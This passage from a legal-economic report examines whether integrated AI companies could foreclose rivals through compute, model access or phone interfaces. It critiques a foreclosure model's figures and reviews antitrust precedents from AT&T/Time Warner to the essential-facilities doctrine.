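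The paper also argues that the developer's advantage lasts as long as it withholds the model. That seems too strong, because the advantage also ends when a competitor builds an equally capable model.

### A ranking the formula doesn't support

Besanson uses the model to compare four companies, with data from April 2026.

| Company | Predicted quality gap | Besanson's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.27 | Highest risk of foreclosure |
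| OpenAI | 0.20 | Elevated, close to Google |
| Microsoft | None given | Able to favour its own choices, but has opened Copilot to Claude |
| Anthropic | About 0.02 for consumers | Low for consumers, elevated for coding tools |

Anthropic's rating is split because it earns most of its revenue from selling API access and would risk that revenue by treating customers badly, but its own Claude Code competes directly with coding tools such as Cursor that run on its models. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic gives Claude Code preferential service.

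The ranking looks reasonable, but the numbers don't follow from the formula. For Google, Besanson sets α at 0.80, the margin at 0.40, γ at 1 and the number of rivals at 20. The first two multiply to 0.32. With 20 equal rivals, B can be at most (1 − A) ÷ 20, so A × [(1 − A) + B] is largest when Google has half the market, where it equals 0.2625. The largest possible gap is then

0.32 × 0.2625 = 0.084

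Subtracting any lost API revenue would lower that figure, yet the paper reports 0.27, with a range of 0.20 to 0.33. Even with a single rival, the formula couldn't give more than 0.16.

Including the lost revenue makes the mismatch worse. With Besanson's standard values of 0.15 for the API price and 0.5 for both ρ and η, the paper's equations give rivals a quality of at least 0.19 and Google's own app at most 0.08, whatever Google's market share. Google would be serving its competitors better than itself, which Besanson calls implausible.

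The order of the companies is doubtful too. OpenAI's inputs, 0.75 and 0.50, multiply to 0.375, so at equal market shares the formula gives OpenAI a stronger incentive to discriminate than Google. Besanson says the ranking depends mainly on margins and on how many products a company has integrated, but the formula includes neither integration nor switching costs. The paper gives no value for Google's share, although Besanson says readers can reconstruct the gaps from its tables. The ranking is best read as Besanson's informed judgement about the four companies.

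Besanson describes the figures as illustrative and acknowledges that there was no systematic public data on a quality gap as of April 2026. The same caution should apply to the paper's estimate that discrimination costs the public $66 billion a year, which Besanson uses to argue for neutrality rules. The estimate multiplies numbers of users by an assumed loss per user, so it presupposes that the discrimination exists.

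Besanson suggests that researchers look for foreclosure by sending identical requests through a company's own app and through its API at the same time of day, over several months, and comparing speed, errors and limits. The comparison would be imperfect because apps add their own instructions, stored results and tools, but a large and lasting difference would be better evidence of foreclosure than any calibration.

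### What integration saves

Some actions that hurt an integrated company's rivals may also make its own product cheaper or better. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model this trade-off for an AI developer and a "deployer" that adapts the developer's model for its users. Their example of a deployer is Cursor, which combines models from several developers and is now a SpaceX product.

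Xu and colleagues consider two periods. Only one developer's model is available in the first, and a newcomer offers another in the second. If the developer and the deployer merge, the deployer no longer pays a fee for each use, so it has more reason to invest in adapting the model. But the merged firm uses only its own model, even when the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. Which effect is larger depends on k, which measures how much the deployer's experience with one model reduces the cost of continuing with it.

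With the paper's illustrative numbers, merging doubles the deployer's effort in the first period, from about 3.1 to 6.25. If experience has no value (k = 0), merging also cuts effort in the second period, from about 14.1 to 6.25, because the firm has turned down the better option, and users lose overall. Users gain if k is above roughly 0.17; the model allows values up to about 0.27. Xu and colleagues find the same pattern for the two firms' joint profit and for total welfare, each with its own threshold.

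The main case in the economic model assumes that the merged firm refuses rival AI models completely. If the firm can instead use the newcomer's AI model for some of its work, the harm from merging shrinks and the benefits grow. By this analysis, a merged SpaceX and Cursor would be less worrying if it still offered Claude than if it offered only Grok. The economic model covers developers and apps but not ownership of data centres.

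The compute layer also offers savings. In their 2024 article *Digital Empires Reinforced?*, Głowicka and Málek point to the high fixed costs of chips, data centres and training. A company that runs many products on the same machines leaves fewer of them idle, and companies may not invest at all if they expect to share the revenue with too many competitors. They also describe a shortage in which the largest cloud companies got most of the server processors while other buyers went without. Such a shortage gives developers a good reason to join forces with a cloud company, but it also makes exclusion by the cloud company effective.

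Barnett argues that partnerships between platforms and developers capture these savings without much risk of foreclosure. Few investors would have put billions into a company with no proven way to make a profit, so without Microsoft, OpenAI might have remained an obscure start-up. Barnett asks critics to show how an independent developer could have entered the market as quickly without such a partnership.

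The partnership also became less exclusive over time, so if Microsoft meant to keep OpenAI's technology to itself, it failed. OpenAI first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the companies replaced that promise with a right of first refusal for Microsoft, and in October they dropped that right. By then OpenAI had licensed its chatbot to Apple and was reportedly selling business products for less than Microsoft charged for competing ones. Microsoft and its venture fund also took part in about 132 investments in generative AI, including in OpenAI's competitors Mistral and Inflection.

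This is strong evidence against blocking such investments, but weaker evidence that exclusive terms are harmless. The partnership continued after exclusivity ended, which suggests that OpenAI could have had the money and the computers without exclusive terms, at least by 2025.

Barnett accepts that an integrated firm can harm competition by denying rivals an input or a route to customers, but only if those rivals are at least as efficient as the firm. Otherwise the law would harm the public by protecting weak competitors. This test is sensible for a mature industry but harder to apply where companies improve by serving users, as in Xu and colleagues' model, because a newcomer that loses access early never gets the chance to become efficient.

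Barnett's argument also applies better to partnerships than to ownership. OpenAI could negotiate an end to Microsoft's exclusive terms, but Gemini's developer is part of Google and can't leave. Google may save a lot by designing chips for its own models, and a rule that split the company could eliminate those savings, but demoting Claude on Android would not add to them.

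## How courts and merger authorities have treated foreclosure

Competition authorities most often weigh the savings from integration against the risk of exclusion when one company wants to buy another. If the two operate at different levels of a supply chain, officials usually ask whether the merged firm could hurt its rivals by withholding an input or a route to customers (ability), whether it would profit from doing so (incentive), and whether customers would be worse off (effect on competition). The European Commission put these questions into its guidelines in 2008, and American courts and agencies ask similar ones.

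A merged firm's ability to foreclose rivals depends mostly on what else they could use. Its incentive depends on how the sales it gives up compare with the customers it wins over, as with the cloud company that cuts off a rival assistant. In the last step, officials consider the savings from a merger and the competition that would remain, so that they don't block it merely because one competitor would suffer. They usually have to predict all of this before the merger takes place, and judges don't always believe the predictions.

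### AT&T and Time Warner

In 2016 AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, agreed to buy Time Warner for about $85 billion. Time Warner owned the Turner channels, including CNN, which DirecTV's competitors also carried. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger, arguing that the threat of losing the channels would be enough to let Turner charge those competitors more. It didn't expect AT&T to actually withdraw the channels.

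Carl Shapiro, the government's economist, modelled the negotiation. Before the merger, a blackout would cost Turner its fees and some advertising and bring it nothing in return. After the merger, some of the viewers who left a blacked-out cable company would sign up with DirecTV, so AT&T could better afford a failed negotiation. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the fee goes up by half of what AT&T would earn from those viewers. Per subscriber of the cable company, that is

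fee increase = ½ × L × d × v

Here L is the share of the cable company's subscribers who would leave during a blackout, d is the share of those leaving who would switch to DirecTV, and v is DirecTV's monthly margin on each subscriber it gains. With made-up values of 10 percent for L, 30 percent for d and $60 for v, the fee rises by 90 cents a month. If only 5 percent would leave, it rises by 45 cents.

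Judge Richard Leon ruled for AT&T in June 2018, partly because the result of Shapiro's model depended so heavily on inputs like these. Leon found the estimate of how many subscribers would leave unreliable, and gave more weight to evidence from AT&T's economist, who had found no increase in fees after earlier mergers between channels and distributors. Turner had also promised distributors that for seven years they could take fee disputes to arbitration, with no blackout while a dispute was pending, and the model didn't account for this promise. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019 but didn't reject the bargaining theory itself.

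The theory fits compute well. If Google expected some of Claude's users to move to Gemini after a failed negotiation with Anthropic, it could demand a higher price for its chips without refusing to supply them. But to block a merger on that ground, a government would need good evidence of how many users would move, and there have been few supply cut-offs among AI companies from which to estimate that number.

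### Illumina and Grail

Illumina makes most of the machines that laboratories use to read DNA. In 2021 it paid $7.1 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Other companies were developing similar tests on Illumina's machines and had no good substitute for them, so Illumina had the ability to hurt these companies. It also had the incentive to do so, because it stood to earn much more from a successful Grail test than from selling supplies to Grail's competitors.

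Illumina offered those competitors 12-year contracts that guaranteed them the same prices and access as Grail. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that Illumina could still favour Grail in ways that are hard to cover in a contract, such as technical support, and in 2023 it ordered Illumina to divest Grail. A federal appeals court found enough evidence that Illumina had both the ability and the incentive to foreclose Grail's competitors, but it sent the case back because the FTC had required Illumina to prove that the contracts would remove the harm almost completely. Illumina then decided to divest Grail, which became independent in June 2024.

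The ruling on Illumina's purchase of Grail helps AI start-ups because the court accepted that a merger can harm competition in research before anyone has a market share. Most of Grail's competitors had nothing on sale yet. But the court also gave weight to promises of equal treatment, as the judges in the AT&T case had done, and a cloud company buying an AI developer would offer similar promises. Such promises are fairly easy to check for price but much harder to check for speed or usage limits.

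### Nvidia and Arm

The nearest precedent for compute is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs Nvidia's competitors also license. Nvidia announced the $40 billion deal in 2020. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that authorities mainly feared Nvidia would limit rivals' access to Arm's designs or make rivals' products work less well with them. Either could have slowed the movement of data inside competitors' servers.

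The FTC sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm from SoftBank, which British and European officials were also investigating. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal two months later. The case shows that authorities will oppose a merger that gives control of a widely used chip technology to one of its users. But no court ruled on the evidence, so the case gives little guidance on what a government would have to prove.

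Nvidia met less resistance when it bought Mellanox, which made the equipment that connects processors inside data centres. The European Commission approved the $6.9 billion purchase without conditions in December 2019, reasoning that even if Nvidia used Mellanox's products to win sales of its processors, only a small part of the processor market would be affected. Jackson and Hogg add that China's authority required Nvidia to supply customers on fair terms, keep its products compatible with those of others and protect rivals' confidential information, and that it has since reportedly opened a case over possible breaches. The Commission's forecast may have been reasonable at the time, but it came three years before ChatGPT, when few people expected data centres full of connected AI processors to become Nvidia's main business.

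### Microsoft and the browser

When a company excludes rivals without buying another company, American courts apply Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. The leading modern case is *United States v. Microsoft*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2001.

Windows then ran on more than 90 percent of the relevant personal computers. Netscape's browser, Navigator, ran on both Windows and competing systems. If programmers had started writing software for the browser instead of Windows, people could have changed operating systems without losing their programs. Microsoft set out to keep Navigator away from users. Its licences stopped computer makers from removing the icon of its own browser, Internet Explorer, and it gave internet providers such as AOL favourable terms for promoting Explorer over Navigator.

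The court held that much of Microsoft's conduct was illegal, even though Navigator couldn't yet replace Windows and might never have done so. The government only had to show that the conduct was reasonably capable of helping Microsoft keep its monopoly. But the judges overturned an order to split the company in two, and it ended up with rules on its conduct instead.

An AI assistant could threaten a search engine or a phone's operating system in much the same way, by becoming the place where people start every task. It would be enough for a plaintiff to prove that Google excluded assistants to protect a monopoly it already had, even if it has no monopoly in AI. In August 2024, a federal judge found that Google had a monopoly in search.

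### Google's paid defaults

The judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had broken Section 2 by paying to be the exclusive default search engine on browsers and phones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes the findings in detail, from the winning side's point of view. Google paid $26.3 billion for defaults in 2021, almost four times what it spent on everything else connected with search. About half of American searches went through browsers and phones covered by the exclusive contracts.

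Competitors lost data as well as users. Search engines improve by recording what people search for and which results they click. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of such data, and Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. The payments also discouraged Apple, which received $20 billion in 2022, from launching its own search engine.

Google argues in its appeal papers, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, that it won customers fairly and that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience. Google probably did have the best search engine. But Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 to be free to choose other defaults while still receiving a share of the revenue, and Google refused both times. Google would have had less reason to insist on exclusivity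 if it had expected to win on quality alone.

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December. The restrictions last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

| Remedy | Mehta's decision | Who is appealing |
|---|---|---|
| End exclusive default contracts | Ordered; distributors must be free to change defaults every year | Google contests the finding of liability behind it |
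| Ban payments for search defaults altogether | Refused | The government |
| Force Google to sell Chrome | Refused | Nobody |
| Share search data with qualified competitors | Ordered: one copy of parts of the search index, and some data on users' behaviour | Google |
| Supply competitors with search results and text advertisements | Ordered for five years; in the first year, results for at most 40 percent of a competitor's queries | Google |

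The ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's own generative AI products, so Google can't pay a phone maker to carry Gemini and no other assistant. Google itself had proposed this measure. The remedies also let AI companies apply for the search data and results if they have a plan to compete in search, but Google is fighting that measure on appeal.

The growth of AI also persuaded Mehta to be lenient. He thought continued payments were "more palatable" because AI companies had more money to compete than traditional search engines did. OpenAI's success supports this view, but a start-up without OpenAI's money or users would still have to outbid Google. The government warns that Google could use its search profits to hold back AI competitors before they are established. Mehta acknowledged that phone and browser companies would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay the most,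 but he worried more about harming those companies by stopping the payments. He has said he may reconsider if competition doesn't recover.

The remedies weaken Google's control of one route to users, but they do not restrict its compute, including its chips and data centres, or its investments. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025.

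Google filed notice of its appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to pause the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own notice on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The appeals court hadn't set a date for oral argument when the government filed its brief on 21 October, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

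### Android in Europe

European authorities and courts reached a similar result with a lighter burden of proof. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google over its contracts with Android phone makers, which tied its app store to its search engine and browser. The contracts also barred them from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. A lower court struck out the part of the case about payments for exclusivity across a maker's whole range and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal.

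Google argued that the Commission must prove its contracts could shut out a rival as efficient as Google. Barnett proposes much the same test for AI. The judges held that the Commission doesn't always need such proof, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Google Android* (2026). PPC Land's *Google loses efficiency test defense* reports their reasoning that, where data and network effects are important, exclusion can prevent an equally efficient rival from ever emerging, so the authority may have no such rival to examine.

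The court also accepted that users tend to stay with preinstalled apps, and that Google hadn't shown that quality alone explained its popularity. This will help any authority that objects to a preinstalled AI assistant on a dominant phone system, though not necessarily in time. Google's rivals first complained in March 2013, more than 13 years before the final judgment, while ChatGPT went from launch to over a billion weekly users in less than four years.

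### xAI's case against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone, in the first big American lawsuit over a phone's default assistant. They alleged that the deal was exclusive and protected two monopolies. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* gives the plaintiffs' estimates of market share as 65 percent of American smartphones for Apple and 80 percent of chatbots for OpenAI.

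In November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman let X Corp's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI proceed, in a brief order that expressly took no view of the merits (BNN Bloomberg, *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp’s lawsuit for now*, 2025). On 14 September 2026, Musk's companies asked to drop their claims against Apple. Neither side disclosed the terms. Apple and OpenAI had always denied that their arrangement was exclusive (Constantin, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, 2026). The court has since refused to let OpenAI see the settlement (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

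The claims against OpenAI continue, and a jury in Fort Worth will hear them in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Musk's companies may find exclusivity hard to prove, since iPhone owners could always install Grok and Apple has since made a deal with Google for Gemini. With Apple out of the case, the court is also less likely to decide when a phone company may favour one assistant over others. Private plaintiffs can settle even when a ruling would have benefited the public.

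### Why AI partnerships have mostly escaped review

Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor, cloud supplier and distributor without asking any competition authority for approval. Merger laws generally apply only when one company gains enough control over another, and Microsoft's early investments gave it a share of OpenAI's profits but not control of its board.

British merger law has an unusually low threshold for review, called "material influence", but the Competition and Markets Authority still decided in March 2025 that it couldn't investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI further. The authority had begun looking at the partnership in December 2023. It believed that Microsoft had probably gained material influence when it first invested in 2019 and hadn't gained actual control since. The authority normally has four months to act on a completed deal, so it was years too late to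 review the original investment. It gave some weight to OpenAI's recent move to depend less on Microsoft's cloud, and it made clear that it wasn't declaring the partnership harmless.

Hiring a company's staff can have much the same effect as buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the team at the AI developer Inflection and licensed its technology. Jackson and Hogg report that the British authority treated this as a merger but found it unlikely to reduce competition substantially, and that the German authority found it fell below the national thresholds for review.

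In the United States, FTC staff published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff worried that the deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that nobody else has. Some of the contracts required the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law. According to Jackson and Hogg, no authority had completed an enforcement action directly about AI infrastructure as of November 2025, though several had opened investigations into chip designers.

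Several countries have given their merger authorities "call-in" powers to review deals that fall below the usual thresholds. These powers became more important in September 2024, when the Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission had lacked the authority to review Illumina's purchase of Grail, a company with no European sales. Jackson and Hogg warn that using call-in powers too often or inconsistently could create a lot of legal uncertainty.

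American antitrust agencies may already have more legal power than they have tried to use. The Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares if it may substantially lessen competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23 percent stake in General Motors, because the stake had helped du Pont become the carmaker's main supplier of paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares about 30 years before the government sued. A cloud company that owns part of an AI developer and sells it computing power is in a similar position. However, Anthropic buys computing power from several cloud companies, so the government would struggle to show that Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic had shut out the others.

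### Companies that build both layers themselves

Merger law does little about a company that grows into joint control. Google bought Android in 2005 and DeepMind in 2014, when both were small. It designed its AI chips and built its data centres, browser and search engine largely by itself. When Google opens another data centre or puts Gemini on another phone, there is no merger for an authority to review. US authorities can challenge an old purchase, but doing so is difficult. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its acquisitions of Instagram and WhatsApp, and a judge ruled against the agency in November 2025 because he found that Meta no longer had a monopoly.

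The law on conduct applies however a company grew, but a plaintiff has to prove that the company has a monopoly (in Europe, a dominant position) and that it excluded competitors. Google meets the first condition in search, but it owns only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, far less than American courts normally require for a monopoly. Hidden steering meets the second condition only if it also keeps competitors out. A company that slanted its assistant's answers about an election would probably not break competition law, no matter how many people it misled.

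Integration can also be a good defence. In the 1970s IBM faced claims that it had unfairly tied memory to its processors, and the court sided with IBM because the combined product was technically better. Google could make the same argument about building Gemini deeply into Android, and it might be right.

A compute owner would have an even simpler defence, that it needs the chips itself. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, imagines that Microsoft dominates cloud computing and stops supplying every AI developer except OpenAI. If Microsoft had spare capacity it could have sold at a profit, a plaintiff would have an easy case. If Microsoft instead used the chips to make its own model much better, Microsoft would easily win, even though its competitors would have lost just as much.

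Slawson expects most real disputes to fall in between, with a company taking back its chips and improving its own model only slightly. That slight improvement could defeat the claim under the strictest American decisions on refusals to deal. A less strict court would still have to work out the company's motive. Slawson suggests checking whether the company kept adding compute after its model had stopped improving, when it could have rented the chips out at a profit. Investigators could do this only if they understood machine learning well and the company published its training results.

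## The essential-facilities doctrine in the United States

Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a monopolist must share an asset on fair terms with competitors that can't do business without it and can't reasonably build their own. American courts have sometimes ordered such sharing. Applied to AI, the doctrine might require a cloud company to rent chips to a rival developer, or Google to give Claude the same features on Android as Gemini. The doctrine is an exception to the general rule that a company may choose its trading partners, a rule that a Justice Department report traces to a 1919 Supreme Court decision. European law has a counterpart with a different test.

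### The railway terminals of St. Louis

Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). Twenty-four railways met at St. Louis, but none ran through the city, because the Mississippi was in the way and a bridge cost too much for each railway to have its own. A ferry company and two toll bridges, each with connecting tracks on both banks, competed to move railway cars across the river. In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and several railways founded a company that gradually took over all three. By the time the government sued, 14 railways owned the company, and any one of them could veto a new member.

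The bridges were open to every railway on equal terms, but trains could reach them only over the connecting tracks, so whoever controlled the tracks controlled the crossing. The owners pointed out that they let other railways use the terminals at the same charges they paid themselves. The Supreme Court found this insufficient because the owners' contracts gave the other railways no right to equal charges. In Pettit's terms, the ten outside railways therefore depended on the owners' permission to cross the river.

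The government wanted to split up the company. The justices saw great advantages in a single system, so they told the owners to open it instead. Any railway could become an owner on equal terms, or use the terminals as a non-owner on terms as nearly equal as possible. A federal court would settle disputes, and would break up the company if the owners didn't produce an acceptable plan. The final decree, issued in 1914 by the Eastern District of Missouri in *United States of America vs. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis*, also let the court admit a railway while its dispute was pending, in return for a financial guarantee.

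The Supreme Court based its ruling largely on the geography of St. Louis, which it called "most extraordinary". It said that elsewhere, competitors could normally build a terminal together and exclude others, since those others could build their own.

### Power lines and telephone exchanges

Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, 91 percent of the towns in its area. Its franchise in each town lasted 10 to 20 years, and residents of some towns voted to run their own systems when the franchise expired. A new town system had to buy power in bulk and bring it in over transmission lines, which usually belonged to Otter Tail. The company refused to sell the towns power or to transmit power they bought from other suppliers. Elbow Lake, Minnesota, built its own generating plant, while Hankinson, North Dakota, gave up on running its own system and renewed Otter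 Tail's franchise.

In *United States v. Otter Tail Power Co*, Devitt (1971) ordered the company to sell power to the towns and carry power for them, at compensatory rates approved by the Federal Power Commission. The Supreme Court upheld this part of the order in 1973, four to three. Otter Tail had argued that more and more towns would leave if it couldn't refuse them. Justice William Douglas replied for the majority that, under the Sherman Act, a company is expected to protect itself with better service and lower costs. The dissenters would have left the matter to the commission, which knew more about electricity than a court did.

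Neither ruling used the phrase "essential facilities doctrine". John Taladay, a competition lawyer, dates its first known use by a court to 1977, in an essay in Competition Policy International's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023). The standard version of the test comes from a case about telephones. MCI wanted to compete with AT&T in long-distance lines for businesses. It could build radio towers between cities, but it could reach its customers' offices only through the local telephone networks, which AT&T's subsidiaries controlled. AT&T refused many of the connections. Cudahy (1983), in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co*, listed four things that a plaintiff has to prove:

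1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI proved all four elements for the local networks. It would have had to lay millions of miles of cable to duplicate them, which regulators wouldn't have allowed, and AT&T had no legitimate technical or business reason to refuse. The appeals court also upheld the jury's finding that AT&T had knowingly given MCI unsuitable equipment and procedures. AT&T insisted on making each connection at the customer's premises, although it had concluded in its own study that this would lead to "degraded service" and higher costs. A monopolist can therefore break the law by connecting a competitor badly, as well as by refusing to connect it.

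MCI also wanted to connect its lines to AT&T's long-distance network to serve cities it hadn't reached, but it lost on this point. The court found no proof that AT&T's long-distance lines were essential, because MCI's main business was building lines of the same kind. Anthropic would have a similar problem if it claimed a right to use Google's data centres while itself leasing about $125 billion worth of data centres.

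### Ski passes, telephone orders and Windows

The Supreme Court has never adopted the four elements. It had an opportunity to do so in 1985, in a dispute between the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands, which owned the fourth. For years the two companies had sold a joint six-day ticket and divided the revenue according to how many skiers used each mountain. In 1978 the larger company offered Highlands a fixed 12.5 percent, well below its usual share, and ended the ticket when Highlands refused. The larger company also wouldn't sell Highlands its daily lift tickets, even at full price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5 percent to 11 percent in four years.

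A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which was tripled under antitrust law, and the trial judge ordered the companies to bring back a joint ticket. An appeals court agreed, partly because it considered the ticket an essential facility. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) without deciding whether the doctrine was valid. The larger company had ended a successful arrangement and turned away paying customers without a normal business reason, so the jury could conclude that it was giving up money now to weaken a competitor later.

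The Court took a much narrower view of the duty to share in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 federal law required Verizon to open its local telephone network to competitors. A New York law firm that was a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon was filling competitors' orders late or not at all. The Court ruled for Verizon. Unlike the ski company, Verizon had never chosen to deal with its competitors, and it didn't sell these parts of its network to the public. The justices also saw little need for antitrust law where regulators could already order access and punish delays.

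In passages that Taladay quotes, the Court referred to "the uncertain virtue of forced sharing" and said it had "never recognized such a doctrine", but it didn't reject the doctrine either. Under the Court's reasoning, if Congress required cloud companies to share compute, courts might dismiss antitrust claims because a regulator was in charge, even if that regulator enforced the rule weakly.

*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) dealt with control of an interface. In 1994 Microsoft showed outside developers how their programs could use certain features of the coming Windows 95, then withdrew its support for those features. Novell said this delayed its word processor, WordPerfect. Bill Gates had written that he wanted to give Microsoft's own Office software an advantage, but the appeals court in Denver still ruled against Novell. It required proof that Microsoft had ended a profitable arrangement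 at a short-term loss, and that doing so made sense only because it would harm competition. The court looked at Microsoft's total profits, so gains in Office sales could offset any lost Windows sales.

This way of counting favours companies with joint control and is most lenient where exclusion is most profitable. In the earlier invented example, the cloud company with a strong assistant gave up $4 a month for each of its rival's users and gained $6 from those who moved to its own assistant. If the gain came quickly, the company would have sacrificed nothing, and a claim like Novell's would fail. The cloud company with the weak assistant lost $1 per user overall, so it would be easier to sue.

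In a case against Facebook, a trial court combined these rulings into a three-part test, which Slawson sets out. The monopolist must have dealt with the competitor voluntarily before, it must still sell the same product to similar customers, and it must have given up short-term profit for an anticompetitive purpose. A start-up that never had a contract with Google's cloud would fail on the first condition. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic would meet the first condition and probably the second, but SpaceX could argue on the third that it needed the chips to train Grok. Under this test, a cautious monopolist also has a reason never to begin dealing with a competitor.

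### Should courts order sharing at all?

In 1989 the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda published the best-known attack on the doctrine, arguing that judges had applied it without any principle to limit it. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* quotes him asking whether "everything we have is up for grabs". It adds that the MCI test is circular, because a facility counts as essential if it meets the four elements, and the first element already assumes that it is essential.

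Areeda's other objections were that forced sharing discourages investment and that courts are bad at setting prices. These are closely connected. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has only an even chance of paying off. Ignoring interest, its owner will build it only if success would bring in at least

$10 billion ÷ 0.5 = $20 billion

A judge who considered only the successful data centre might think it fair to set an access price that recovered just the $10 billion it cost. Nobody would have built it on those terms, because the price would not compensate investors for the risk of failure. Competitors would also have less reason to build their own data centres if they expected a court to give them access to somebody else's.

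Nikolas Guggenberger, a legal scholar who wants to revive the doctrine and expand it for digital platforms, calls many of the usual criticisms myths. One is that a monopolist has nothing to gain by taking over a neighbouring market. Economists have used models of foreclosure to give good reasons to doubt that claim since the 1990s. Guggenberger also rejects the fear that courts can't administer the doctrine. In one respect, access to digital platforms is easier to administer than access to railways, because platforms already connect thousands of outside companies through standard software on standard terms. A judge wouldn't have to design anything to order Google to offer Claude a connection that Gemini already uses.

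A fair price for compute would be hard for a court to set. A court can order a cloud company to charge a competitor what it charges its other customers, but the company's own AI laboratory doesn't pay a market price. The company could therefore raise prices equally for all outside customers and still leave its laboratory better off. In the railway, electricity and telephone cases, a federal commission already regulated the industry and could help with such problems. No American agency sets prices for compute. The judge in the Aspen case had no regulator to help either, but the order only had to restore a book of ski coupons.

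The objection that the doctrine lacks a limiting principle seems weaker, at least against the MCI test. The court that applied the test rejected MCI's claim to the long-distance network, so the test can rule out some claims. The concern about investment depends on the asset. It is serious for a data centre that has not been built, but much less so for a phone operating system that has been profitable for years.

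Other critics of current law would change it without reviving the doctrine. Erik Hovenkamp, in the Competition Policy International collection, argues that *Aspen* and *Trinko* lead courts to ask the wrong economic questions about platforms. The danger is usually that a platform's owner will use its control to shut out rivals in a neighbouring market, as Microsoft did with the browser, and Hovenkamp wants judges to examine that danger directly. This would fix the main problem with *Novell*, because the owner's gains in the neighbouring market would no longer count in its favour. Thomas Nachbar, in the same collection, worries that the doctrine distracts courts from asking what the monopolist did wrong. Nachbar would use mandatory sharing as a remedy but would not treat a refusal to share as a separate ground for liability.

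### Compute, models and interfaces under the four elements

The table applies the MCI test to three assets that an AI company might ask a court to open.

| Element | Frontier-scale compute cluster | API access to a frontier model | Dominant phone or messaging interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the monopolist? | Probably nobody; Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the world's AI compute | Probably nobody; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing models | Possibly Apple or Google for phones, or Meta for messaging; the market's boundaries would be in dispute |
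| Is duplication practical? | Not for most start-ups; slow but possible for the largest developers | Very expensive, but several companies have done it | Hardly; users, app makers and contacts would all have to move |
| What counts as denial if access is only slowed? | Late delivery, low priority, sudden interruptions | Long delays, tight usage limits, a weaker model than the owner's app uses | Missing features, extra taps, no access to the assistant button |
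| Is there room for a competitor? | Often not, during a shortage | Usually, unless chips are short or the model is dangerous | Nearly always, though security and privacy can justify some limits |

A claim for access to compute is weak on the last element, the feasibility of providing access, as well as the first. In the MCI case, the court accepted that limited space can be a legitimate reason to refuse a competitor, citing an earlier dispute over a building for produce sellers. A cloud company whose chips are all in use could give the same reason. If a judge ordered it to serve a competitor anyway, another customer would lose capacity, and the judge would in effect be deciding which company could train its model.

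A claim for access to a model is stronger when its developer is far ahead. In April 2026, a security company outside Project Glasswing could have argued that no other model could do what Mythos Preview did. But Anthropic had a credible safety reason for restricting the model, had never sold it to the public, and expected competitors to catch up within 6 to 12 months of June. Most antitrust cases would barely have begun by then. A coding company such as Cursor could more plausibly complain of slow service, since Claude Code competes with it, but Cursor can also buy from other developers.

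The interface is the best of the three candidates for an essential facility. A phone company can usually give a competing assistant the features its own assistant has at little cost and without taking them from anyone else. A plaintiff would still have to prove a monopoly. According to Taladay, American courts typically want a market share above 70 percent and almost never find a monopoly below 50 percent. Musk's companies put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65 percent, which would leave the result uncertain.

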